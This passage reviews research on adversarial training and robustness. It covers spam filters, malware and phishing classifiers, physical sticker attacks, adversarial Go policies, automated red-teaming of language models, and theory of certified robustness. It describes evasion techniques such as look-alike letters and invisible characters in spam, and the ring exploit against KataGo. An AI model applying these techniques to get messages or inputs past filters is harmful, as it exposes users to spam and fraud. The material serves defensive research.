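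TRADES trains the network to keep its output steady around clean images, most of which it labels correctly, but not around attacked images that it labels wrongly. If the network gives the right label up to a distance of 0.08 from a clean image in one direction, and an attack moves the image 0.1 in that direction, the attacked image is only 0.02 past the boundary. It is next to a large region where training has favoured the true class, so a second attack, meant to change the wrong label, can easily move the image back into that region.

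For the other 980 images, the second attack did not restore the right answer. It is not a defence by itself, because a user doesn't know which predictions are wrong. Attacking every prediction would also turn some right answers into wrong ones, and an attacker who knew about this step could look for images that are still misclassified after it.

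## Results from spam filters, malware detectors, physical objects and game programs

Outside image benchmarks, attackers rarely have to stay within a norm ball. A spammer can change a message in any way that leaves it understandable, and a Go player can make any legal move. Anyone training a defence has to guess which of these options an attacker will use.

### Spam filters

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, studied filters that judge a text message by its content alone. Their attacker can send messages to a filter and see how it classifies them but can't look inside it, and must preserve the meaning of any message it alters. Six of their nine attacks visibly change common spam words, for example by adding a letter or a space or substituting a similar word. The other three exploit how computers encode text by inserting invisible characters, swapping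 letters for look-alikes from other alphabets, or adding control codes that reverse the display order. The researchers sent altered messages between real phones and found that the reordering codes were lost in delivery, so that attack works only in the laboratory.

They then trained BERT, a language model, as a spam filter in three ways. Ordinary training used no attacks, full adversarial training added examples of all the attacks to the training data, and limited training added only examples with inserted letters or invisible characters. The altered messages were generated once, before training, whereas PGD training attacks the current network at every update. The table gives the share of altered spam that each filter caught. Some of the figures for limited training come from subtracting the published gaps.

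| Attack | Ordinary | Limited | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted letter (in limited training) | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Invisible characters (in limited training) | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Extra space | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Four other visible changes | 95.2–97.2% | 98.5–99.5% | 98.7–99.5% |
| Reordering | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Look-alike letters | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

On the five held-out attacks that make visible changes, limited training came within 2.3 points of full training. The gap was 4.0 points for reordering and 19.8 for look-alike letters. A Cyrillic "а" and a Latin "a" look the same to a reader but are different characters to a computer, and neither of the two training attacks makes such substitutions. Salman and colleagues therefore call the protection class-bounded, meaning that it carries over to attacks of the same family but much less to attacks that work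 by a different mechanism.

The ordinary filter already caught at least 94% of the spam with visible changes, so there was little to gain on that family. Limited training achieved about two thirds of full training's improvement on look-alike letters (38 of 58 points) but only half on extra spaces, so the boundary between the families is much less clear by this measure. But phone users care about the remaining failure rate, and the limited filter still missed a fifth of the messages with look-alike letters.

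The test also has two problems. Salman and colleagues evaluated the fully trained filter on altered messages they had generated earlier, not on new ones designed to beat it. Their paper is also inconsistent about whether the examples for full training came from the training set or the test set. If they came from the test set, full training looks better than it should, and the reported gaps are too large.

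Full adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered messages by only 0.4 points, but raised the share of legitimate messages marked as spam from 0.30% to 0.82%. If 5% of incoming messages are spam, about one in seven flagged messages would be legitimate, compared with one in 18 for the ordinary filter. Salman and colleagues also combined the limited filter with two other models and flagged a message if any of the three did. The combination caught 88.6% of the spam with look-alike letters, but also flagged 2.94% of legitimate messages. At the same 5% rate, more than a third of flagged messages would be legitimate.

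### Security classifiers and malware

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) tested classifiers that detect phishing websites and malicious network traffic. The inputs are lists of features, such as the length of a web address or the number of bytes sent. The attacker can change every feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations, an ℓ∞ budget applied to features instead of pixels. The robustness score is a classifier's average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3.

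Rajhans and Khawarey added FGSM examples with a budget of 0.05 to a small neural network's training data, which raised its score by about 0.08 to 0.12 and lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 4%. Surprisingly, PGD was a weaker attack than FGSM. Before adversarial training, the network scored 0.725 on the phishing data under PGD and 0.610 under FGSM. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to the projection step, but the small step size seems a simpler explanation. Ten PGD steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, while FGSM uses the whole budget of up to 0.3 in one step. PGD became the stronger attack once the steps were 0.05 or larger.

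They also tested two models built from decision trees, which are common in security products. A random forest averages the answers of many trees, and XGBoost adds up small corrections from one tree after another. Neither has a useful gradient, so the researchers trained them on examples from Square Attack, which needs only the model's output scores. The two held-out attacks were ZOO, which estimates a gradient by nudging each feature slightly, and HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted labels.

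How far the protection carried over depended on the model and the data:

- On network traffic, XGBoost's score rose by 0.075 under Square Attack, 0.045 under ZOO and 0.081 under HopSkipJump.
- The random forest gained 0.156 under Square Attack on the same data, but almost nothing under the other two.
- On phishing sites, XGBoost's score under Square Attack doubled from 0.372 to 0.755.
- The random forest lost 0.049 on phishing sites under the very attack it had trained on, perhaps because the training budget was too large.

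These tests used 300 examples per dataset, and only 120 for HopSkipJump, so the smaller changes may be noise.

The choice of attack affected the scores more than adversarial training. Before that training, XGBoost scored 0.98 on phishing sites under ZOO and 0.36 under Square Attack. XGBoost's output changes in steps, so a small change to a feature usually has no effect and ZOO estimates a gradient of zero, which is an unintended form of gradient masking.

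ZOO shifted XGBoost's SHAP values even when it failed to change the model's predictions. SHAP values divide a prediction among the input features, and analysts use them to decide what to investigate. Rajhans and Khawarey measured this drift only for models without adversarial training, so their study doesn't show whether the training makes explanations more stable. Their stability index divides each model's drift by that model's own maximum, so on one dataset XGBoost scored as more stable than the random forest even though its explanations had drifted about ten times as far.

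Many of the altered records could not exist. The number of packets in a network connection limits the number of bytes, for example, but the attacks change the two independently. A real attacker has fewer options, so these scores may underestimate how robust the classifiers are in practice.

The same problem arises with malware detectors, which Rajhans and Khawarey didn't test, because the altered program still has to run. Suppose a detector records which system functions a program calls. An attack on the features could delete the call that encrypts a victim's files, but ransomware without that call is harmless. But an attacker can add any amount of unused code, which may change some features far more than a norm budget allows. A norm ball therefore contains changes that no working program could produce and leaves out others that are easy to make.

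Norm-based training can still be useful despite this mismatch. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) cites earlier work by Tong and colleagues in which such training protected malware detectors against attacks that real programs could carry out. The 2019 paper's own experiments on images had a different result.

### Eyeglass frames and stickers

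Wu and colleagues considered an attacker who wears patterned eyeglass frames to fool face recognition, or puts stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier reads it as another sign. The attacker can colour a small area in any way but can't change the rest of the image. The frames cover 6.5% of a face image. Changing those pixels can move the image a Euclidean distance of up to about 99, while changes within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 can move it at most 12.

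The researchers simulated the frames and stickers digitally, on photographs of ten people and on 40 images of stop signs. They trained networks with PGD at several ℓ∞ budgets, in some cases raising the budget in stages. Against strong versions of the eyeglass attack, the best of these networks was less than 40% accurate, and its accuracy on unaltered images was below 70%. On stop signs, most of the networks did little better than one with no adversarial training, and the best was less than 50% accurate against the stronger attacks.

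The training had worked against the attacks it was meant for. One face network, trained in stages up to a budget of 16/255, kept 73.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, while the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the protection doesn't carry over to physical attacks because they differ too much from ℓ∞ attacks.

They then kept the min-max form of PGD training and replaced its perturbation set with rectangles. For each training image, the attack works as follows:

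1. Slide a plain grey rectangle over the image and find the position where it raises the loss most.
2. Fix the rectangle there, and run PGD on the pixels inside it with a very large budget.
3. Train on the result with the original label.

Trying every position is slow, so a faster version tries only a few where the gradient is large. The rectangles covered about 10% of a face image and 5% of a sign.

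On stop signs, this training gave over 90% accuracy under the sticker attack, or about 85% with the faster search. The network still classified every unaltered stop sign correctly, and its accuracy on all traffic signs was about 95%, compared with 98.7% for the ordinary network. The training also worked much better than ℓ∞ training against eyeglass frames and against square patches covering up to 20% of a face.

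The network trained on rectangles, not on the exact shape of eyeglass frames. But the researchers chose the rectangle because it resembled the attacks they wanted to stop, which all cover part of the image with arbitrary colours. The test set is also small, with only 40 stop signs, so each sign counts for 2.5 percentage points. The simulation left out printing and changes in viewing angle, which a real sticker has to withstand, so real attackers may have a harder time.

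### Go programs

KataGo, a free program that plays Go, beats the best human players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained only to beat KataGo. It wins by exploiting KataGo's failure to detect danger to a group of stones that forms a ring until it is too late to save the group. The opponent is otherwise so weak that amateurs can beat it. A human expert learned to carry out the attack without a computer.

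*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences for the Go program KataGo. The first was KataGo's developer's earlier addition of positions with ring-shaped groups to its training games. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat that adversary. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, to see whether the network's design caused the weakness.

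Each defended program then faced adversaries trained against it. These adversaries could run the program's network on any position but couldn't use its gradients. "Search" is the number of steps the defended program spends exploring continuations before each move, and more search makes it stronger.

| Program under attack | Adversary | Search | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
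| Added positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | New ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

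All three defences failed, although the first two made attacks harder. The version of KataGo with added positions never lost to the original adversary. After nine rounds, the program beat all the earlier adversaries in the series, but a new adversary trained with less than 5% as much compute as the program won 81% of games at low search. In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

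Most of the other successful attacks still used rings, but these differed in size, position or the arrangement of the stones inside. People can barely tell these variants apart and defend against all of them in the same way. The program's defence didn't carry over even between these variants. This seems to contradict the spam results, but Salman and colleagues used fixed examples, while Tseng and colleagues let the attacker train against the finished defence. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute.

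An adversary attacks a Go program by playing a game of legal moves against it, and the attack succeeds if the adversary wins. The attack has no original input to alter slightly, no norm ball and no true label, so Tseng and colleagues define robustness by other standards, such as how much computation it takes to train a winning adversary and whether the program makes game-losing mistakes that a person wouldn't.

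The search for attacks also takes far more computation. PGD training finds new adversarial examples for every batch, tens of thousands of times in a typical run. The Go experiment ran for only nine rounds, and training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a Go program might become fully robust with a large enough collection of attacks, which would require a way to find them with much less computation.

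### Language models

Searching for harmful inputs is slow for language models too, partly because text can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can. Latent adversarial training avoids this problem by perturbing the signals between the model's layers, where small steps along a gradient are possible. Tseng and colleagues list it among the methods that could reduce the computation needed to find attacks. Other researchers train a second model to write the attacks. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that a model trained against such an attacker resisted several separately developed attacks much better than the baselines, with the clearest lead on the kind of attack its training had focused on. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) scales up this idea. Its attacker improves by playing against a varied set of defenders, and OpenAI used its prompts to train GPT-5.6. The paper reports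 high robustness on a broad set of tests, including some unlike the training data, but adds that robustness "remains far from solved".

### Official guidance and deployed systems

NIST's 2025 taxonomy lists adversarial training among the few defences that have proved resilient, but this judgement covers a class of methods, so a buyer can't use it to determine whether a particular product will withstand a particular attacker. Randomized smoothing is also on NIST's list, yet Wu and colleagues measured less than 20% accuracy for it in the eyeglass test, even under fairly weak attacks.

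Developers publish little about whether their products use adversarial training. Salman and colleagues tested three spam-filtering phone apps without access to their internals. The apps caught 78% to 90% of ordinary spam, but only 40% to 43% when the messages contained look-alike letters. The researchers reported this to the developers six months before publication and had received no reply by publication.

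KataGo and GPT-5.6 are exceptions, since both are in public use and their adversarial training is documented, though Tseng and colleagues had to take many of the details about KataGo from its developer's posts on Discord and Reddit. Neither system relies on PGD training, TRADES or MART, so they provide no direct evidence of how well those methods work in deployment.

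## Mathematical results on what adversarial training can achieve

A theorem can settle whether a network's weaknesses come from the training method or from the task, which tests on particular networks can't do. But this only works for data simple enough to describe exactly. The striped example behind TRADES proves that clean and robust accuracy conflict for some data. Researchers still disagree about whether they conflict for photographs.

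### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues studied the kind of data that Tramèr and Boneh later used in their example of two incompatible attacks. One strong feature equals the label $y$ (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise, while many weak features are each slightly correlated with $y$. Suppose there are 100 weak features, each normally distributed with mean $0.3y$ and standard deviation 1. Each one has the same sign as $y$ only 62% of the time, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

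An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.6 can shift the mean of every weak feature from $0.3y$ to $-0.3y$. The average of the weak features then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign because the attacker can't move a value of 1 below 0.4.

Take 1,000 inputs, and ignore the rare cases where the average is misleading without an attack. On 50 of the clean inputs, the strong feature contradicts the weak ones and is wrong. After the attack, it contradicts them on 950 inputs and is right. The two groups look the same to the classifier, so it must trust the strong feature equally often in both:

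| How often it trusts the strong feature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 0% |
| 20% of the time | 99% | 19% |
| 80% of the time | 96% | 76% |
| Always | 95% | 95% |

In general, let the strong feature be right with probability $p$, and let the weak features have mean $\eta y$. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least $1 - \delta$, its robust accuracy against a budget of 2η or more is at most

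$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

This limit comes from the data distribution, so more training examples don't help. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that adversarial training is necessary in this setting. When the weak features are slightly stronger, a standard linear method reaches over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, while its adversarially trained version reaches $p$ for both clean and robust accuracy.

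Their evidence that real images have this structure is limited. On MNIST, an ordinary linear classifier gave weight to pixels only weakly related to the label, while a robust one did not. This shows that adversarial training removes weak features, but a better set of features might still be both accurate and robust.

### Classes that are far apart

In the example by Tsipras and colleagues, the two classes overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether image classes do too, by measuring the ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels:

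| Dataset | Closest two training images | Closest test and training image | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

On CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 levels out of 255 in at least one pixel value, so changing every pixel value in both images by up to 8 levels can't make them identical. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images.

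Yang and colleagues then proved that if all classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier labels every input correctly, even after any change smaller than $r$. It picks the class whose nearest member is closest to the input. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other class. A change smaller than $r$ alters each distance by less than $r$, so the input's own class is still the nearest. For CIFAR-10, $r$ would be about 27 levels, more than three times the usual budget.

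Constructing this classifier requires every image that could ever belong to each class, but a trainer has only a sample. Separation within a sample is also a weak condition. A set of 50,000 random-noise images with random labels would almost certainly satisfy it, because two such images nearly always differ greatly in at least one of their 3,072 values. Yet nobody could predict the labels of new noise images. The theorem therefore rules out overlapping classes as one possible reason for a conflict, but it doesn't show that any training method can find the robust classifier.

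Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the difficulty is generalisation. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 44% of attacked test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the robust accuracy of TRADES from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering clean accuracy. Dropout didn't improve the robust accuracy of PGD training. All these figures come from 10-step PGD attacks, so stronger attacks would probably lower them.

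### A loss of accuracy from too little data

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even when a perfect robust model exists and every altered example has the right label. The paper studied linear regression with fewer examples than parameters, where many models fit the data exactly and the method picks the one whose weights have the smallest Euclidean length.

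Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training example is the input (0, 0, 1) with target 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 1). Now add an altered version of the example, (1, 1, 0), whose true target is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both are (0.5, 0.5, 1).

The new model is closer to the truth on the first weight and further from it on the second. Which error matters more depends on how much the inputs vary. If the average squared value is 1 for the first input and 10 for the second, and the two are uncorrelated, the average squared error on clean data is:

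| Model | Weights | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| Without the altered example | (0, 0, 1) | $1 \times 1^2 = 1$ |
| With the altered example | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | $1 \times 0.5^2 + 10 \times 0.5^2 = 2.75$ |

The extra example fixed the sum of the first two weights but not how it was split between them, and the preference for small weights led to a poor split. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that clean error can't rise if the combined examples determine all the weights, or if all inputs vary equally and independently. In this case, adding a third example such as (1, 0, 0), with its correct target, would recover the true weights.

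They also proved that robust self-training removes the trade-off in linear regression. This method uses an ordinary model to label unlabelled inputs, then trains a robust model on those inputs and the original examples. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every training-set size they tried.

A preference for simple models can also help adversarial training. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness* that ℓ∞ adversarial training of a similar linear model is equivalent to LASSO, a standard method that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. LASSO tends to do well when only a few inputs matter, so adversarial training could improve clean accuracy on such data.

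### Where these explanations disagree

The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data. In the example by Tsipras and colleagues, the attack produces inputs that nearly always belong to the other class when they occur naturally. Yang and colleagues assume that no change within the budget can produce such inputs, and Raghunathan and colleagues assume that the attack never changes the right answer.

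If weak features cause the loss of accuracy, it should remain however large the training set is, but if too few examples cause it, it should shrink as the set grows. The two groups' experiments showed opposite trends. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it when there were many. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images.

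Later results on CIFAR-10 favour Raghunathan and colleagues. Adding generated images raised the clean accuracy of networks trained with TRADES by several points. The highest-ranked network on RobustBench has 93.68% clean accuracy, only 1.1 points below the ordinary network in the same table. But that ordinary network is smaller and had no extra images, so a fairer comparison might show a larger gap.

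### How many examples robust learning needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a robust classifier can need far more examples than an accurate one. In their Gaussian model, each of the two classes is a cloud of points in $d$ dimensions, one centred at $\theta$, a vector of length $\sqrt{d}$, and the other at $-\theta$. Every coordinate has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, which may grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$.

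A single example $(x, y)$ is enough for 99% clean accuracy if the classifier uses $yx$, which equals $\theta$ plus noise, as its weights. Reaching 99% robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ budget ε by averaging $yx$ over more examples takes a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, unless the budget is very small. No learning method can do much better, because with fewer than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, every method has an expected robust error close to 1/2.

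For example, let $d$ = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25, and let every entry of $\theta$ be +1 or −1. With one training example, each weight is the true ±1 plus noise five times as large, so the weights average about 4.1 in absolute value. On a new clean input, the noise mostly cancels, and the margin averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of 2,550. But the attacker can lower the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is about 10,200.

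| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 47% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | about 93% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The difference grows with the dimension. With $d$ = 100 million and σ = 50, one example still gives over 99.9% clean accuracy, but this method needs more than 100 examples for 99% robust accuracy.

In the proof for all learning methods, the attacker applies the same change to every input in a class. With few examples, the best estimate of the centre $\theta$ has small entries because the data leave so much uncertainty. The attacker subtracts this estimate from inputs of one class and adds it to inputs of the other. The two classes then can't be told apart using only those training examples, so no classifier can do better than guess. With enough examples, the entries of the estimate exceed the attacker's budget, and the attack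 stops working.

The required number of examples depends heavily on the data, and photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every coordinate is +1 or −1. A threshold at zero undoes any ℓ∞ change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust accuracy as well as standard accuracy. MNIST images are nearly black and white, which helps explain why robust accuracy is so much higher on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Building thresholds into a network reduced the number of MNIST images it needed to become robust but made no difference on CIFAR-10.

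### When a larger budget creates errors

In the theorems above, a prediction is correct if it matches the label of the original image. This makes sense only if no allowed change alters what the image shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when this assumption fails. It defines an invariance-based adversarial example as an altered input that people would give a new label but for which the model keeps the old one.

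Suppose an image shows a 3. A change of size 0.35 turns it into a 5, while another of size 0.45 only smudges the 3. A network robust up to 0.3 may still misclassify the smudged digit. A network robust up to 0.5 classifies the smudged digit correctly, but it must also classify the 5 as a 3. No single budget rules out both errors, because the change that alters the digit is smaller than the one that only smudges it.

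A distance without this problem would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because a classifier could use it to copy the label of the nearest known example. Perceptual distances such as LPIPS can therefore reduce the problem but are unlikely to remove it.

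They tested this on MNIST by altering digits within an ℓ∞ budget, both automatically and by hand, and asking 40 people to label the results. At a budget of 0.4, 37% of the automatic changes and 88% of the handmade ones led people to agree on a new label. They then ran a network with a mathematical proof of 87% robust accuracy at that budget:

| Altered digits | Network agrees with people |
|---|---|
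| 100 automatic | 63% |
| 50 handmade | 12% |

The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label, which is now often wrong. The network kept that label on 96% of the automatically generated examples.

Networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often, and even those trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network. Unlike the protection, the harm extends beyond the training budget. A network trained at 0.2 made more invariance errors at 0.3 and above than an undefended one.

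Ordinary tests miss these errors because the test set contains few such images. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps predict whether a digit is an 8, and small changes to the image barely affect that number. A network can gain robust accuracy by relying on it, although a person wouldn't identify an 8 this way. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

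These examples also limit what we can conclude from the distances Yang and colleagues measured. On CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between classes is 27 levels, but Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which changes of 25 levels reliably fooled people. An altered image can look like another class while still being far from every image of that class in the dataset.

### Why low training loss proves nothing

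PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst loss within the budget, so a low loss after PGD training does not prove that the network is robust. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound on the worst loss. If that bound is low enough for an image, no allowed change can make the network misclassify it.

The simplest upper bound comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates lower and upper limits on the value of each unit, one layer at a time. Suppose an attacker can set $x_1$ anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and $x_2$ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. The first layer computes $u = x_1 + x_2$, which lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and $v = x_1 - x_2$, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. If the output is $u + v$, IBP gives a range of 0.6 to 1.4. The true range is 0.8 to 1.2, because $u + v = 2x_1$. IBP's range is wider because it treats $u$ and $v$ as independent, although $u$ is lowest when $x_2$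 is low and $v$ is lowest when $x_2$ is high.

These errors build up over many layers, so IBP can rarely certify a network that was not trained for it. Exact verification avoids the errors, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete for ordinary ReLU networks, and no known method solves such problems quickly in all cases. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training, includes a PGD-trained MNIST network with 98.97% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.1. The verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten digits within 1,000 seconds each, although the network may well be robust on them.

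Training a network so that its robustness can be proved lowers its accuracy a lot. One certified CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 and 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The TRADES network on the same leaderboard has 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% under AutoAttack, though its robustness isn't guaranteed.

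Recent methods combine IBP with adversarial training. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) add a loss term that trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained network on attacked images. They claim the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks on several benchmarks.

Another approach limits how fast the outputs can change. A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if a change of size $s$ in the input moves the output scores by at most $Ls$. For ℓ2 changes, the prediction can't change within a distance of

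$$\frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With $L = 1$ and scores of 0.9 and 0.5, this distance is 0.28, or 72/255. Calculating it takes one pass through the network. Brau and colleagues stress that such a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, so a wrong prediction can also be certified.

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduced a Lipschitz-bounded network called BRONet. Here are its CIFAR-10 results, together with those of two interval methods that the paper lists, SABR and STAPS:

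| Budget | Method | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | SABR | 52.0% | 35.3% |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | STAPS | 79.8% | 62.7% |
| ℓ2, 36/255 | BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| ℓ2, 72/255 | BRONet | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| ℓ2, 108/255 | BRONet | 81.6% | 42.5% |

Lipschitz-based methods have the highest certified accuracy for ℓ∞ at 8/255, above SABR's 35.3%, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). For ℓ2, *LipNeXt* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than earlier networks on every measure except CIFAR-10 at 108/255, where AOL, a method from 2022, leads with 49.0%. The best ℓ2-trained network from Wang and colleagues had 84.86% accuracy under attack at the larger budget of 128/255, but that accuracy is not certified.

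Certificates don't extend the protection to other norms either. BRONet's accuracy falls to 21.0% under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255.

### Agreement and conflict with experiments

Experiments support the prediction that robust learning needs more data. Extra images raise robust accuracy more than changes to the loss or the network do, and enough of them can eliminate robust overfitting. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies the amount of training data as a major obstacle, based on experiments with Lipschitz-bounded networks.

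However, a shortage of data can't explain all the failures. Wang and colleagues gained 9 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 using images from a generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to every method that uses a given set of examples, including one that first trains a generator on them. The earlier networks must therefore have been below the limit on robust accuracy achievable with those 50,000 images.

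Estimates of the highest possible robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 also appear to conflict. The argument by Yang and colleagues suggests that 100% is possible, while Bartoldson and colleagues predict a ceiling near 90%. Part of the difference comes from how a correct answer is defined. In the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, the attack had changed some images so much that most people agreed with the network's "wrong" answer. A classifier with 100% robust accuracy would have to give these images their original labels, so it would make the invariance errors that Tramèr and colleagues describe.
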